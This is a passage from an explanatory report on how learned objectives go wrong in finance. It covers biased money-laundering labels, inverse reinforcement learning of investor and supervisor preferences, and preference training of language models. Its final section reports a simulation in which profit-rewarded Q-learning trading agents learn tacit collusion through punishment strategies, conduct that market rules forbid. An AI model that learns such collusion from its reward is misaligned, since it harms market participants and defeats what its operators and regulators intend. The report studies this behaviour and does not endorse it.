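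*KONTOGRAPH* (2026) tested detectors on simulated payments, where researchers can compare the labels with the truth. Only 14.5% of the criminal payments received a confirmed label, and the simulated process confirmed evasive forms of laundering only about half as often as standard ones. A model that can tell the two apart will learn to score evasive payments about half as high as it should, relative to the others. If every criminal payment had the same chance of a label, the missing labels would do limited harm, because the model's estimates would all be too low by the same factor and the ranking would stay correct.

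Missing labels also distort the test of a model. If a detector flags 100 criminal payments and 14.5% of them have labels, about 15 count as successes and the other 85 as false alarms. *KONTOGRAPH* acknowledges that its ranking of models depends on these biased labels. Its percentages come from an invented payment system, so they are weak evidence of how many crimes a real bank misses.

### Reports filed out of caution

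A firm that fails to report a launderer may face a penalty, while an unnecessary report takes little more than staff time. This encourages defensive reporting, in which a firm files a report mainly to show that it is complying. In a 2019 review cited by Goldar and colleagues, the Law Commission, which advises the British government on law reform, found that financial institutions without clear feedback tended to report defensively.

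According to *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*, banks generally get little feedback on the reports they file. An analyst who files 50 needless reports may never find out, and all 50 enter the training data with the same label as a report that led to an arrest. If the analyst filed them because an examiner once criticised the bank for overlooking a certain kind of transfer, the model learns to flag that kind of transfer.

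Experience does not necessarily correct such habits. Goldar and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of anti-money-laundering staff in banking. The researchers compared risk assessments with court outcomes and found that experienced professionals did no better than novices.

### How old labels steer new investigations

Once a bank uses a model to choose whom to investigate, the model influences its own future labels. Suppose the bank in the example can again carry out 25,000 investigations, and the customers with the highest scores, whom it investigates, are all shops. It finds 250 launderers among them. It finds none among the property companies because it didn't investigate any, so the new data make those companies look entirely clean.

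The bank might instead divide its investigations in proportion to past reports. Shops then get 20,000 investigations and companies get 5,000. Investigators again report 200 launderers among the shops and 50 among the companies, so the new labels seem to confirm that shops are four times as risky. Either method produces 250 reports, the same total as in the year before the bank adopted the model, so a manager who watches only the total won't notice the problem. The Q-learning investors that stopped holding their fund shares had the same problem, because they no longer received the results that would have corrected them.

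In this example, the bank could find the error by dividing reports by investigations, which gives 1% for both groups. That works because the investigators chose customers at random. Real investigators choose cases that already look suspicious, so the companies they examine are not typical. A sounder check is to reserve some investigations for customers picked at random, but this takes many investigations when reports are rare. The data from the Norwegian insurer that Goldar and colleagues studied had one laundering report for roughly every 17,000 legitimate claims. A random check of 1,000 claims would probably find no laundering unless unreported laundering were far more common than reported laundering.

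The example shows how a feedback loop can arise, but not how strong such loops are in practice. Some evidence from Norway points to habits that could start one. The share of claims that the insurer investigated varied over time, which Goldar and colleagues think may partly reflect changes in staffing, regulatory pressure and investigators' focus. A model could learn to treat features typical of periods with many investigations as signs of crime. To reduce this risk, Goldar and colleagues removed some legitimate claims from periods with few investigations. This balances the data over time, but it can't show which claims investigators should have examined within each period.

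### The Norwegian insurance study

Criminals can use insurance to turn stolen property into clean money. For example, a criminal can insure a stolen car, report it damaged and receive a payout that looks legitimate. Goldar and colleagues wanted to catch such claims before the insurer, Fremtind, paid them. They used claims by individuals from January 2020 to December 2025, divided into four classes.

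| Class | Claims | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Laundering | 148 | Fremtind denied the claim and filed a SAR |
| Fraud | 1,582 | An internal investigation concluded that it was fraud |
| Fraud investigation | 1,800 | Investigators suspected fraud but lacked the evidence to report it |
| Legitimate | about 2.5 million | Nobody investigated the claim |

They compared three definitions of the target. One model learned to separate laundering from legitimate claims, with the fraud classes left out. Another learned to separate all claims investigated for fraud or laundering from legitimate ones. A third estimated the probability of each of the four classes. All three used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds small trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. The models had 66 pieces of information about each claim and customer, all available when the customer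 filed the claim.

Since investigators can review only a small share of claims, Goldar and colleagues devised a score called the Budget-Weighted Capture Rate:

capture rate = 0.25 × R(2%) + 0.50 × R(4%) + 0.25 × R(6%)

R(2%) is the share of all laundering cases that appear among the 2% of claims the model ranks as most suspicious, and R(4%) and R(6%) are defined the same way. If those three shares are 40%, 60% and 70%, the capture rate is 57.5%. A laundering case in the top 2% counts fully, one between 2% and 4% counts as three quarters, and one between 4% and 6% counts as a quarter. Random ranking would score 4% on average. Fremtind would not disclose how many claims it can review, but considers 2% to 6% realistic.

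The researchers tested each model on four successive periods, training it only on earlier claims. Every test period contained 29 laundering cases. They repeated this with four random samples of legitimate claims.

| Earlier laundering cases available | Laundering only | All investigated claims | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 46.3% | 57.3% | 47.0% |
| 61 | 48.3% | 73.9% | 57.1% |
| 90 | 52.4% | 61.0% | 59.1% |
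| 119 | 65.7% | 66.8% | 68.1% |
| Average capture rate | 53.2% | 64.8% | 57.8% |

On average, the model trained on all investigated claims did best, even though its labels did not distinguish laundering from fraud. Goldar and colleagues conclude that having more suspicious examples helped. The table supports this, because the model's lead over the laundering-only model almost disappeared once 119 laundering cases were available. The lead averaged 11.6 percentage points, or between three and four cases per test period. The four random samples all contained the same laundering cases, so they add little evidence about how the models would do on new ones. The comparison is also inexact because the laundering-only model's test data contained no fraud claims.

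Average precision gives a more mixed result. It is the share of laundering among the claims ranked at or above each laundering case, averaged over all laundering cases. The model trained on all investigated claims averaged 2.3%, the four-class model 2.2% and the laundering-only model 1.4%. But in each of the last two periods the four-class model scored 3.5%, against 1.0% and 1.9% for the model trained on all investigated claims. With enough examples, it may still be worth teaching a model to tell laundering from fraud.

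Even a good capture rate leaves investigators with a lot of work. In one sample, the last test period had about 172,000 claims, so reviewing 4% means reading nearly 6,900. If the model catches two thirds of the 29 laundering cases, about one in 360 of the reviewed claims is laundering, though others will be fraud that the insurer also wants to stop. Goldar and colleagues report that the model outperformed Fremtind's existing rules, but the insurer did not disclose by how much.

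Goldar and colleagues report which information mattered for only one model, the one trained on all investigated claims. They measured how much each group of features improved the training objective when the trees used it. The customer's insurance products, premium payments, past claims and details of the current claim accounted for 85% of the improvement. Age, income and other background information contributed much less, although insurance activity may partly reflect them. These figures mainly describe what leads to a fraud investigation, because only 148 of the 3,530 claims this model learned to flag were laundering cases.

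### What the insurer's label leaves out

Fremtind's procedures help explain why fraud labels were so useful. The company investigates laundering only after it has begun investigating fraud. Rules against tipping off a suspect also prevent it from refusing a claim on suspicion of laundering alone, so it must suspect fraud as well. Goldar and colleagues excluded customers whom Fremtind had reported without a suspicious claim. A launderer who files an honest claim for a car bought with drug money is therefore either missing from the data or counted as legitimate.

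The legitimate class has a similar gap, since Fremtind settles 99.9% of claims without an investigation. A few experienced handlers largely decide which claims to escalate. A model trained on their choices could apply their judgment more consistently and keep working after they leave, but it would also tend to miss the kinds of fraud they miss.

The 148 laundering labels also vary greatly in strength. Goldar and colleagues describe three of the cases:

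- A customer claimed for a damaged sports car worth about $80,000. Someone had tampered with the engraved chassis number, and the electronic one matched a car reported stolen abroad.
- A customer claimed about $90,000 for a burglary that a locksmith concluded was staged. The customer's recorded income could not explain such expensive possessions, but the investigator decided not to request bank statements that might have settled the matter.
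- A customer claimed about $2,000 for a television. The purchase was genuine, but a company connected to the customer had made it, and the customer couldn't document how the television had passed into private hands.

All three have the label 1, so a probable case of organised car theft and an unresolved question about company accounts count equally as examples of laundering in the training data.

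None of the 148 reports is known to have led to a prosecution for laundering. In February 2026 Goldar and colleagues searched Norway's public database of court decisions for the insurer's name together with the Norwegian word for laundering. They found five rulings, none of them a laundering case against a Fremtind customer. The search could have missed rulings that did not name the insurer, and some cases may still be under way. The lack of known prosecutions doesn't show that the suspicions were wrong, but the insurer has no outside confirmation that they were right, so the model's labels are unconfirmed too.

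### Is a report the right target for a firm?

There is still a good case for training on reports, because the law requires a firm to report suspicion, not to prove a crime. The firm cannot search homes or question witnesses. In Norway, an insurer must file a report if suspicion remains after its internal investigation. A customer who later turns out to be innocent may still have been suspicious at the time, in which case both the report and the label were correct. A model that predicted only convictions would miss many customers whom the firm has a duty to report.

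Convictions would also be a selective label, because they depend on which cases the police pursue and which ones prosecutors think they can win. They may come years after the transaction, while reports arrive sooner and in larger numbers. Predicting the outcome of an investigation is a sensible aim for a compliance department that wants its analysts to spend less time on hopeless alerts.

This argument is convincing for customers the firm has investigated, but much less so for the rest. The firm has a duty to monitor customers as well as report them, and a 0 for someone nobody examined doesn't mean that an investigator would have found nothing suspicious. So even a firm that cares only about its legal duty has reason to treat such labels as unknown. Defensive reports are also a problem for such a firm, because they reflect fear of criticism more than suspicion about the customer.

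Reports are a weaker target for a government that wants less crime. Goldar and colleagues point out that predicting them better can make compliance more efficient without reducing crime, and suggest concentrating on cases where suspicion leads the firm to stop a payment. A stopped payment is a measurable effect, although its value depends on whether the suspicion was right. Training a detector on the judgement of supervisors, rather than that of a firm's own staff, raises similar questions.

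### What FinCEN proposed in 2026

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) administers the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed new rules for the anti-money-laundering programmes that banks, casinos, insurers and other firms must run. In an accompanying summary, FinCEN (2026) promises programmes focused on giving law enforcement "the most highly useful information about the most serious threats."

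The proposed definition of an effective programme is less ambitious. A firm must first establish a programme with suitable policies and controls, independent testing, staff training and a responsible officer in the United States. It must then carry out that programme "in all material respects". A definition FinCEN suggested in 2020 also required a programme to provide highly useful information to the authorities. The 2026 definition does not, so in principle a firm could meet it without its reports ever helping the police. FinCEN does warn firms against "paper programs" that meet the technical requirements without detecting or preventing crime.

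The proposal would encourage useful reporting mainly through enforcement. A bank that had properly established its programme would face major supervisory or enforcement action under the programme rule only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. In deciding whether to act, FinCEN's director would consider how far the bank had provided highly useful information, or had produced results through innovative methods such as AI. The proposal also directs firms to give more attention to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones. It would therefore give banks a reason to make their reports useful, but no formula for measuring usefulness.

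Transparency International U.S. (2026), which campaigns against corruption, supports the proposal's emphasis on usefulness but fears that banks will treat it as permission to do less. It notes that a bank can cut alerts by making its monitoring less sensitive, and wants FinCEN to state that fewer reports do not by themselves show a more effective programme. It also warns that AI can miss corruption if its training data reflect old enforcement priorities. A crime that officials neglected for years will have left few labels to learn from, which is the feedback problem on a national scale.

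The enforcement limit also drew criticism from Transparency International U.S., which argues that a programme can fail in one dangerous area, such as private banking, while working well everywhere else, and that the rule should count this as a significant failure. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a foreign-policy think tank, asks FinCEN to define the threshold so that it doesn't create an enforcement gap. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, requests 24 months to comply instead of 12, and better feedback between examiners, law enforcement and firms.

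The proposal was not yet final in late October 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the other banking regulators' proposals in April but published a matching one in July.

### Could usefulness be a training label?

A bank could label a report 1 if law-enforcement investigators used it and 0 if they did not. This would add information from outside the bank and separate many defensive reports from useful ones. The bank would first need to know what happened to its reports. Congress called for more routine feedback in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. But Transparency International U.S. wrote in 2026 that a firm may still not know whether a report was useful, and asked FinCEN to commit to telling firms regularly.

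Even with feedback, the label would arrive late and depend partly on things the bank can't control. Compliance Alliance's *Something Happening Here…What It Is Ain't Exactly Clear* objects that a bank can control the quality of its monitoring and reporting, but not whether the police use a report well or whether it proves valuable months later. A label of 0 might mean that the report was poor, the police were short of staff, or no relevant case had come up yet. Reports are also hard to judge in isolation. FinCEN, for example, cautions banks not to dismiss signs of structuring, the splitting of transactions to stay below a reporting threshold, as having little value without checking for links to crimes such as drug trafficking.

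Agencies' priorities also change faster than training data. FinCEN must update its national priorities at least every four years, and it acknowledges that the list it issued in 2021 may not cover newer threats. A model trained on what agencies found useful in 2021 could give low scores to the frauds they now most want reported.

Scoring banks by the share of their reports that are useful favours those that file very few, much as the noise-to-signal ratio favours warning models that rarely issue a warning. If the police use 9 of one bank's 10 reports and 200 of another's 1,000, the first bank scores higher. Rewarding the number of useful reports, with no penalty for useless ones, encourages a bank to report almost everyone.

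A bank also could not stop filing a kind of report just because the police seldom use it, since the duty to report suspicion would remain. A June 2026 letter published by the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asks FinCEN to clarify which suspicious activity reports it does not need, and to narrow the expectation to file for transactions that rarely lead to action by law enforcement. If FinCEN did so, officials would openly decide which reports to give up, and a bank's model would not have to infer this from a lack of response by law enforcement.

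For now, the usefulness label is better for deciding which suspicious cases analysts should handle first than for deciding whom to investigate. Only filed reports can receive the label, so it adds no information about customers whom nobody investigated. To learn about those customers, a bank would still have to investigate some of the people its model rates as safe.

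## What changes when the criterion is learned from people's decisions?

A detector trained on suspicious activity reports learns to predict what people decide to report, whatever their reasons. Other methods are designed to infer the goal behind people's decisions, so that a system can pursue it in situations those people never faced. These methods suit purposes that people can act on but can't put into a formula. For example, few investors could state their risk aversion as a number, but most can choose between two portfolios.

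| | Predefined criterion | Learned criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | Whoever writes the formula | The people whose decisions are in the data, and the developer who selects the data and the method |
| Whether others can inspect it | Anyone can read the formula, though its effects may surprise them | A fitted number is readable, but its meaning depends on the method's assumptions; a reward stored in a neural network is much harder to read |
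| How it changes | Someone rewrites it | It can shift whenever the developer retrains on new decisions, even if nobody meant to change the goal |
| Errors it inherits | Omissions and poor proxies | People's mistakes, biases and blind spots, and wrong assumptions about what they believed |

In practice, written and learned criteria overlap, because even with a learned criterion, a developer has to specify which decisions count as evidence and what form the goal can take.

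### How inverse reinforcement learning works

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the best behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it the best. A typical method has four steps:

1. Record the situations a person faced and what they did in each.
2. Estimate how each possible action changes the situation.
3. Propose a reward and calculate how someone maximising it would have acted.
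4. Compare this with the record, adjust the reward and repeat until the two match as closely as possible.

If the person acted optimally, the reward must satisfy

Q(s, a*) ≥ Q(s, a)

for every situation s and every available action a. Here a* is the action the person took, and Q is the long-run value of an action, as in Q-learning.

Many rewards satisfy this condition. Yang, Qiao and colleagues, in *Gaussian Process-Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification*, point out that a reward of zero everywhere always does, because every action is then equally good. Doubling all the rewards also leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The method therefore needs an extra rule for choosing among the candidates. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed an early one in 2000, which favours the reward under which the recorded actions beat the next-best ones by the widest margin.

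### One portfolio, two explanations

An extra rule can exclude silly answers such as zero, but it can't reveal what a person believed. Suppose an investor divides their money between shares and a safe asset. Let w be the fraction in shares, p the premium they expect shares to earn over the safe asset, and σ the volatility of shares. With the variance penalty from earlier, the investor's score is wp − (λ/2)w²σ², which is highest when w = p / (λσ²). An observer can rearrange this to find the investor's risk aversion:

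λ = p / (wσ²)

Suppose the investor holds 50% in shares and volatility is 20%. If they expect a premium of 5%, their risk aversion is 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.04), or 2.5. If they expect 8%, it is 4. A more cautious investor who expects 8% therefore holds the same portfolio as a less cautious one who expects 5%.

Watching an investor for longer may not reveal whether they expect 5%, or expect 8% and are more risk-averse. In either case, they would cut their holding of shares from 50% to 32% if volatility rose to 25%. The difference matters once someone else's forecast replaces the investor's own. Suppose the investor expects 5%, but an adviser assumes they expect 8% and so infers a risk aversion of 4. If the adviser's own forecast is 5%, it will recommend holding 31% in shares instead of 50%. By the investor's own score, this mistake is as bad as losing about 0.18 percentage points of return a year.

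Changes in holdings over time are just as ambiguous. *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization* (2020) uses ten years of mutual funds' quarterly holdings to estimate how risk preferences change. If a fund cuts shares from 50% to 31% of its portfolio, its manager may have become more averse to risk, or may now expect shares to earn a premium of 3.1% instead of 5%.

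In *Robo-Advising*, Wang and Yu (2021) use an investor's past allocations to infer both their risk preference and the returns they expect. But multiplying the risk aversion and every asset's expected return above the risk-free rate by the same number leaves the best portfolio unchanged, however many assets there are. Allocations alone therefore can't determine both, and a further assumption is needed. Wang and Yu, who worked at the asset manager Vanguard, report that their system outperformed the S&P 500 between 2016 and early 2021. That is evidence of good investment performance, but it doesn't show that the system inferred any investor's preferences correctly.

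### Recognising traders by their orders

The ambiguity does less harm if the aim is only to recognise a trader. Regulators' records show who placed each order but not what strategy the trader follows. Yang and colleagues tried sorting accounts by simple statistics such as daily volume and end-of-day holdings, but only 36% of 120 active accounts stayed in the same category for four weeks.

They then tried inverse reinforcement learning on a month of order records for the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500. They described each moment by four measures of the balance between buy and sell orders, plus the trader's own holding. Each of the five could be high, neutral or low, which gives 243 possible situations. The actions included placing and cancelling orders at different prices.

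For each of the ten busiest accounts, they took 80 two-hour samples of trading and inferred a reward from each sample. They then trained a classifier to tell pairs of accounts apart by these rewards. With a simple linear method, the classifier was right 60.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With a more flexible method it was right 96.5% of the time. The flexible method treats the actions a trader takes most often in a situation as preferred to the rest, and assumes that similar situations have similar rewards. (Yang and colleagues put the improvement at 6% in their conclusion, but their tables show 36 percentage points.)

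The linear method had worked well in an earlier study, *Behavior based learning in identifying High Frequency Trading strategies* (2012), which used a simulated market. The researchers could run each simulated strategy until they had seen what it did in every situation, whereas a month of real trading leaves many situations unobserved.

The 96.5% figure is probably too high. Each day's two morning samples overlapped by an hour, as did the two afternoon samples, and the researchers randomly split the samples into 60 for training and 20 for testing. Half the trading in a test sample would therefore usually have appeared in the training data too.

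A reward that identifies an account does not show what the trader behind it is trying to do, which a regulator looking for manipulation needs to know. Nobody had confirmed the strategies used in the accounts in this study, so when Yang and colleagues grouped the accounts by type, they had to check the groups against their own reading of each account's volume and closing positions.

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) considers the related problem of whether a regulator can tell from market data which objectives make a market more stable. It proves that the usual statistics, including volatility, value-at-risk and the frequency of large losses, cannot detect the property that matters most, because they describe returns one period at a time. For example, ten bad days in a row give the same one-day statistics as ten scattered over a year, but they put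 a very different strain on a market.

### Learning a client's tolerance for risk

Robo-advisers, programs that manage people's savings, usually measure risk tolerance with a questionnaire. Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues (2019), in *Robo-advising*, cite an experiment in which the same investors answered six standard questionnaires and the results were only weakly correlated. They propose that the program learn from clients' choices instead.

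Each month, Alsabah and colleagues' program either chooses a mix of shares and a safe asset or has the client choose. Choosing takes the client's time, which they value at 0.08% of the portfolio, based on an hour's pay of about $30 and an average account of $37,500. Since a client's risk aversion may depend on market conditions, the program has the client choose five times in each of three kinds of market. It then averages the risk aversion that these choices imply.

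Alsabah and colleagues tested this on simulated clients whose risk aversion ranged from 2.2 to 8.3. (Their penalty is λ × variance, without the ½, so the earlier investor with a risk aversion of 2.5 would have 1.25 on their scale.) Each choice contained a random error of up to 3. For a client in the middle of the range, the average of five choices would typically be off by about 0.8.

This was accurate enough that, within two years, the program did almost as well as one that knew each client's risk aversion from the start. It also did better than clients who made every choice themselves, even if choosing took them no time, because averaging removed much of the random error.

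The assumptions make the task much easier than it would be with real clients. The program has the expected return and volatility of shares in each kind of market, and clients choose as if they knew these figures too, so each choice corresponds to a single level of risk aversion. Clients' errors are also assumed to cancel out on average. A real client who always holds too few shares because of an exaggerated fear of crashes would lead the program to hold too few as well. Alsabah and colleagues note that their analysis extends to consistent errors of this kind, but a program can't calculate the size of such an error from choices alone.

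Later methods are more ambitious but still face this difficulty. *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data* (2025) estimates three preferences at once: risk aversion, sensitivity to trading costs, and a penalty for environmental, social and governance concerns. The investors are again invented, so researchers can compare the estimates with the true preferences, but the results don't show how real investors would behave.

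*PreFER* (Wang and Wong, 2026) replaces choices with scores. The program proposes one investment at a time, and the client scores how well it suits them. The program can describe each investment by its possible gains and losses and their probabilities. A score shows how far the proposal is from what the client wants but not in which direction, so the client also indicates whether it is too cautious or too aggressive. Wang and Wong prove that, for one standard family of preferences, error-free feedback identifies the client's risk aversion exactly. If the scores are noisy, the program aims only to find a proposal that the client rates highly enough to accept.

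The proof assumes that the client judges each proposal by the market outlook the program has given them. Suppose the program states a premium of 5%, but the client privately expects 8% and has a risk aversion of 4. In the earlier example, this client would be perfectly happy with 50% in shares, and the program would estimate their risk aversion at 2.5 instead of 4. Stating the probabilities makes this mistake less likely, but a client can still disbelieve them. Wang and Wong have not tested their theory on clients.

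### What do fund managers want?

Researchers have also tried to infer the goals of professional investors. Dixon and Halperin (2020), in *G-Learner and GIRL*, began with a simulated investor that traded 99 shares and a bond over 30 quarters. They tried to recover the four parameters of its reward from its trades. Three estimates were within 2% of the true values. The fourth, a target for the portfolio's growth, came out at about 9% per quarter instead of 1%. This was an easy test because the investor was maximising a reward of the form the method assumed.

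Real managers may not maximise any such reward, or may do it badly. *Market Self-Learning of Signals, Impact and Optimal Trading* (2018) states that inverse reinforcement learning needs data from a good policy, though not necessarily the best one. Many methods assume that the person's behaviour is nearly optimal, which is a poor assumption for someone who is still learning. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove that some algorithms can infer such a person's goal with guaranteed performance, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

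Halperin, Liu and Zhang (2022), in *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Asset Allocation Recommendations*, warn that assuming near-optimal behaviour can also pass managers' psychological biases on to the system. The three, who worked at the asset manager Fidelity, used the managers' results to reduce this risk. They took 18 mutual funds' monthly holdings in 11 industry sectors and ranked the funds in each of three groups by total return over 2017 and 2018. They then looked for a reward that would reproduce the ranking, using the formula

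probability that fund B ranks above fund A = e^{R_B} / (e^{R_A} + e^{R_B})

where R_A and R_B are the funds' total rewards. If B's total is higher by 1, the probability is 73%.

The main part of each month's reward is minus the squared gap between the fund's value and a target:

target = ρ × benchmark + (1 − ρ) × η × current value

The rest of the objective penalises large trades and trades that don't match the money flowing into the fund. For six funds that used the S&P 500 as their benchmark, the method estimated ρ at 0.951 and η at 1.247. Halperin and colleagues conclude from ρ that the managers aimed to track the index closely, and from η that they expected growth of 24.7%.

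The conclusion about growth is doubtful. The formula works in monthly steps, so taken literally, the figure means growth of 24.7% a month. The figure may reflect the method more than the managers' intentions. A squared gap penalises a fund for beating its target as well as for missing it, so the funds with the highest returns can receive the highest rewards only if the target is high enough. With these parameters, a fund worth the same as its benchmark has a target about 1.2% above that value. A high η is one way for the formula to produce such a target.

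Halperin and colleagues then trained a second program to maximise the inferred reward by changing how much each fund held in each sector. When they tested it on 2019 data, its portfolios did better than most of the managers' own. But after about seven months, its test performance began to diverge from its training performance. The researchers left users to check for trading costs and effects on market prices.

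The researchers set much of this learned criterion in advance when they chose its four-parameter formula and decided to rank funds by total return. They mention ranking by the Sharpe ratio as an alternative, which could have led them to infer different goals from the same trades.

### Ratings, comparisons and "human preferences"

Developers of language models use the same ranking formula to learn from people's comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two answers to the same request. A separate reward model learns to score the chosen answers higher, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score well.

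Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly. For each pair of answers, it minimises

loss = ln(1 + e^{−βd})

d = ln(p(better) / p₀(better)) − ln(p(worse) / p₀(worse))

where p is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before training, and β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. At the start d is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, d rises to 1.39 and, with β = 1, the loss falls to 0.22.

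Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic (2025), in *FinDPO*, used this method to train a language model to classify financial news as positive, negative or neutral. They call it the first model aligned with human preferences specifically for this task. They trained it on 80% of a set of 32,970 texts that already had labels. For each text, the existing label became the better answer. The worse answer was the untrained model's own classification if it was wrong, and otherwise a wrong label picked at random. Nobody compared two answers to produce these pairs. If a text is already labelled "positive", a pair that ranks "positive" above "neutral" adds no information about what people think.

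Many of the labels didn't come from people either. Sixteen experts in finance and business labelled 4,840 texts, or 15%. A GPT language model labelled another 16,200, or 49%, and the remaining 36% were tweets with existing labels. So for about half of its data, FinDPO learned to match another language model's labels, including any that were wrong.

The training may still have been useful. Iacovides and colleagues report that FinDPO outperformed earlier models by 11% on average at classifying texts, and that a simulated portfolio based on its output earned 67% a year after trading costs. Neither result measures how well the model reflects anyone's preferences. The portfolio test may also overstate the model's performance. It covers 2015 to 2021, and Meta released the underlying model, Llama 3, in 2024, so the training data may already have included information about how these companies fared.

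To learn people's preferences, a developer would have to show clients or analysts alternative answers and record which they chose. Trade-R1 didn't do this either, since it used another language model to score its explanations.

### Should a supervisory AI learn from supervisors?

Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that AI could learn supervisors' aims by watching them work, but they don't test this. The approach is most promising for microprudential supervision, where they note that mistakes do little damage. Suppose a rule requires banks to value their loans "prudently". A system could learn from thousands of past decisions which valuations examiners accept, and perhaps that examiners ask harder questions of banks that have grown very fast. Experienced examiners may know such things without having written them down.

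The same records could also teach the system to be too lenient. Suppose supervisors wanted to act whenever a bank's risk of failure exceeded 5%, which means they considered one missed failure as bad as 19 needless interventions. But they underestimated every bank's risk by a factor of four, so they acted only when the true risk exceeded 20%. A system with accurate risk estimates would mistake this forecasting error for a preference and infer that they considered a missed failure only as bad as four needless interventions. It would then tolerate the same risks as the supervisors did, even though its forecasts were better.

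This is the same ambiguity as the investor's 2.5 or 4, with more at stake. Lobbying, a shortage of staff, or a failure to examine some banks at all could leave a similar record. The last problem also arises with customers whom nobody investigated for money laundering.

Ranking past decisions by their results, as Halperin and colleagues did with funds, might correct some of these errors. But failures are rare, so leniency usually seems to work. If a bank has a 20% chance of failing, doing nothing will look like the right decision four times out of five. Someone would also have to choose which result to rank by, such as failure within two years, and that result would be a predefined criterion.

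Past decisions are a poor guide when the aim changes. If a new law requires supervisors to give more weight to consumer protection, all earlier decisions reflect the old priorities. Danielsson and Uthemann also doubt that a system would learn much from past interventions in financial crises, because the goals of those interventions depended on the circumstances and politics of the time.

An authority trying this could collect better evidence than its archive provides by giving the same files to several supervisors working independently, including files on banks that nobody had acted against. It could also ask each supervisor to estimate the risk of failure separately from recommending what to do. If one supervisor recommends action at an estimated risk of 5% and another only at 20%, they have different criteria. Supervisors who would both act at 5% but disagree about how risky the bank is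 share a criterion and need better forecasts.

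## What do profit-maximising traders learn that market rules forbid?

A trading firm that wants profit can reward an AI agent for exactly that and still end up with conduct that market regulators exist to prevent. Regulators want traders to compete and prices to reflect what people know about an asset, but a profit reward includes neither aim. If restraining competition or distorting a price pays better than honest trading, an agent that maximises profit has reason to learn to do so, even though nobody asked for misconduct.

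### A market with two informed traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a simulated market to find out whether trading agents would learn to restrain competition on their own. In each round, a new asset trades and then pays out its value, v, which averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The market has four kinds of participant:

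- Two speculators know v before they trade.
- Noise traders buy and sell at random, for reasons that have nothing to do with v.
- Information-insensitive investors, such as pension funds hedging a risk, buy when the price is below 1 and sell when it is above 1, whatever v is.
- A market maker sees the total orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who placed them, and sets the price.

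The market maker wants a small inventory and a price close to v, so it chooses the price p that minimises the expected value of

(y + z)² + θ(p − v)²

Here y is the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders, and z = −ξ(p − 1) is the demand of the information-insensitive investors. In the main experiments ξ is 500 and θ only 0.1. The market maker then cares almost entirely about its inventory, and the price is very nearly

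p = 1 + y / 500

A speculator that buys x shares earns (v − p) × x. Suppose v is 2 and the noise traders don't trade.

| | Shares bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both speculators compete | 167 each | 1.67 | 55.6 each |
| Both hold back | 125 each | 1.50 | 62.5 each |
| One breaks ranks | 187.5 and 125 | 1.625 | 70.3 and 46.9 |

Every share that one speculator buys raises the price for both, so a cartel acting as a single buyer would order only 125 shares for each member. But if one speculator orders 125, the other earns most by ordering 187.5. When each places its best order given the other's, both order 167 and earn less than they would in the cartel. A regulator would prefer this competitive outcome, partly because its price of 1.67 is closer to the true value than the cartel's 1.50.

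Dou and colleagues score collusion by where profits fall between these two benchmarks:

score = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning agents, each rewarded with its own trading profit. In each round, an agent observed the current value and the previous round's price and value, then chose one of 15 order sizes. It could not see its rival's orders or send a message. Training continued until neither agent's policy had changed for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. They ran each experiment 1,000 times.

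### Collusion by punishment

When the noise traders' orders were small, with a standard deviation of 0.1 shares, the agents scored about 0.75 and earned about 10% more than they would have in competition. In the example above, a score of 0.75 corresponds to orders of about 146 shares each and a price of 1.58.

To find out what kept the orders small, Dou and colleagues forced one trained agent to trade more aggressively for a single round. It earned more than usual and its rival earned less. In the next round both agents traded aggressively, which reduced both their profits, and they then gradually returned to smaller orders. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. Traders keep their orders small while the price stays near the level that small orders would produce, and trade aggressively for a while after it strays too far. Because profits fall during that period, a trader doesn't gain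 overall from being the first to trade aggressively.

The agents reacted to the price, regardless of who had moved it. A burst of random orders from the noise traders had the same effect as a rival's large order if it moved the price enough. A very small burst caused no reaction on average, while three larger bursts of different sizes led to about equally aggressive trading. When Dou and colleagues removed the previous price from what the agents could observe, the collusion score fell to zero.

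Q-learning can produce this strategy without any reasoning about rivals. Early in training, both agents mostly choose at random. Large orders earn the most against a random rival, so both agents learn to favour them. As random choices become rarer, both agents place large orders almost every time. Prices then move a lot, and the agents' estimate of what they can earn after a large price move falls to the competitive level.

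This also lowers the estimated value of a large order after a small price move. Such an order brings a good immediate profit but leads to the poor situation in the next round, so its estimate keeps falling until a small order has a higher one. When both agents switch to small orders, they earn more, and the estimate for small orders rises. After a large price move, a large order still has the highest estimate, so the agents trade aggressively again.

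An agent with a low discount factor γ gives less weight to future profits, so the bad rounds that follow a large order deter it less. Collusion weakened as Dou and colleagues lowered γ from 0.95 towards 0.05. A developer who sets a high γ so that an agent values long-term profit may therefore also make it more likely to collude.

### Collusion by mistaken caution

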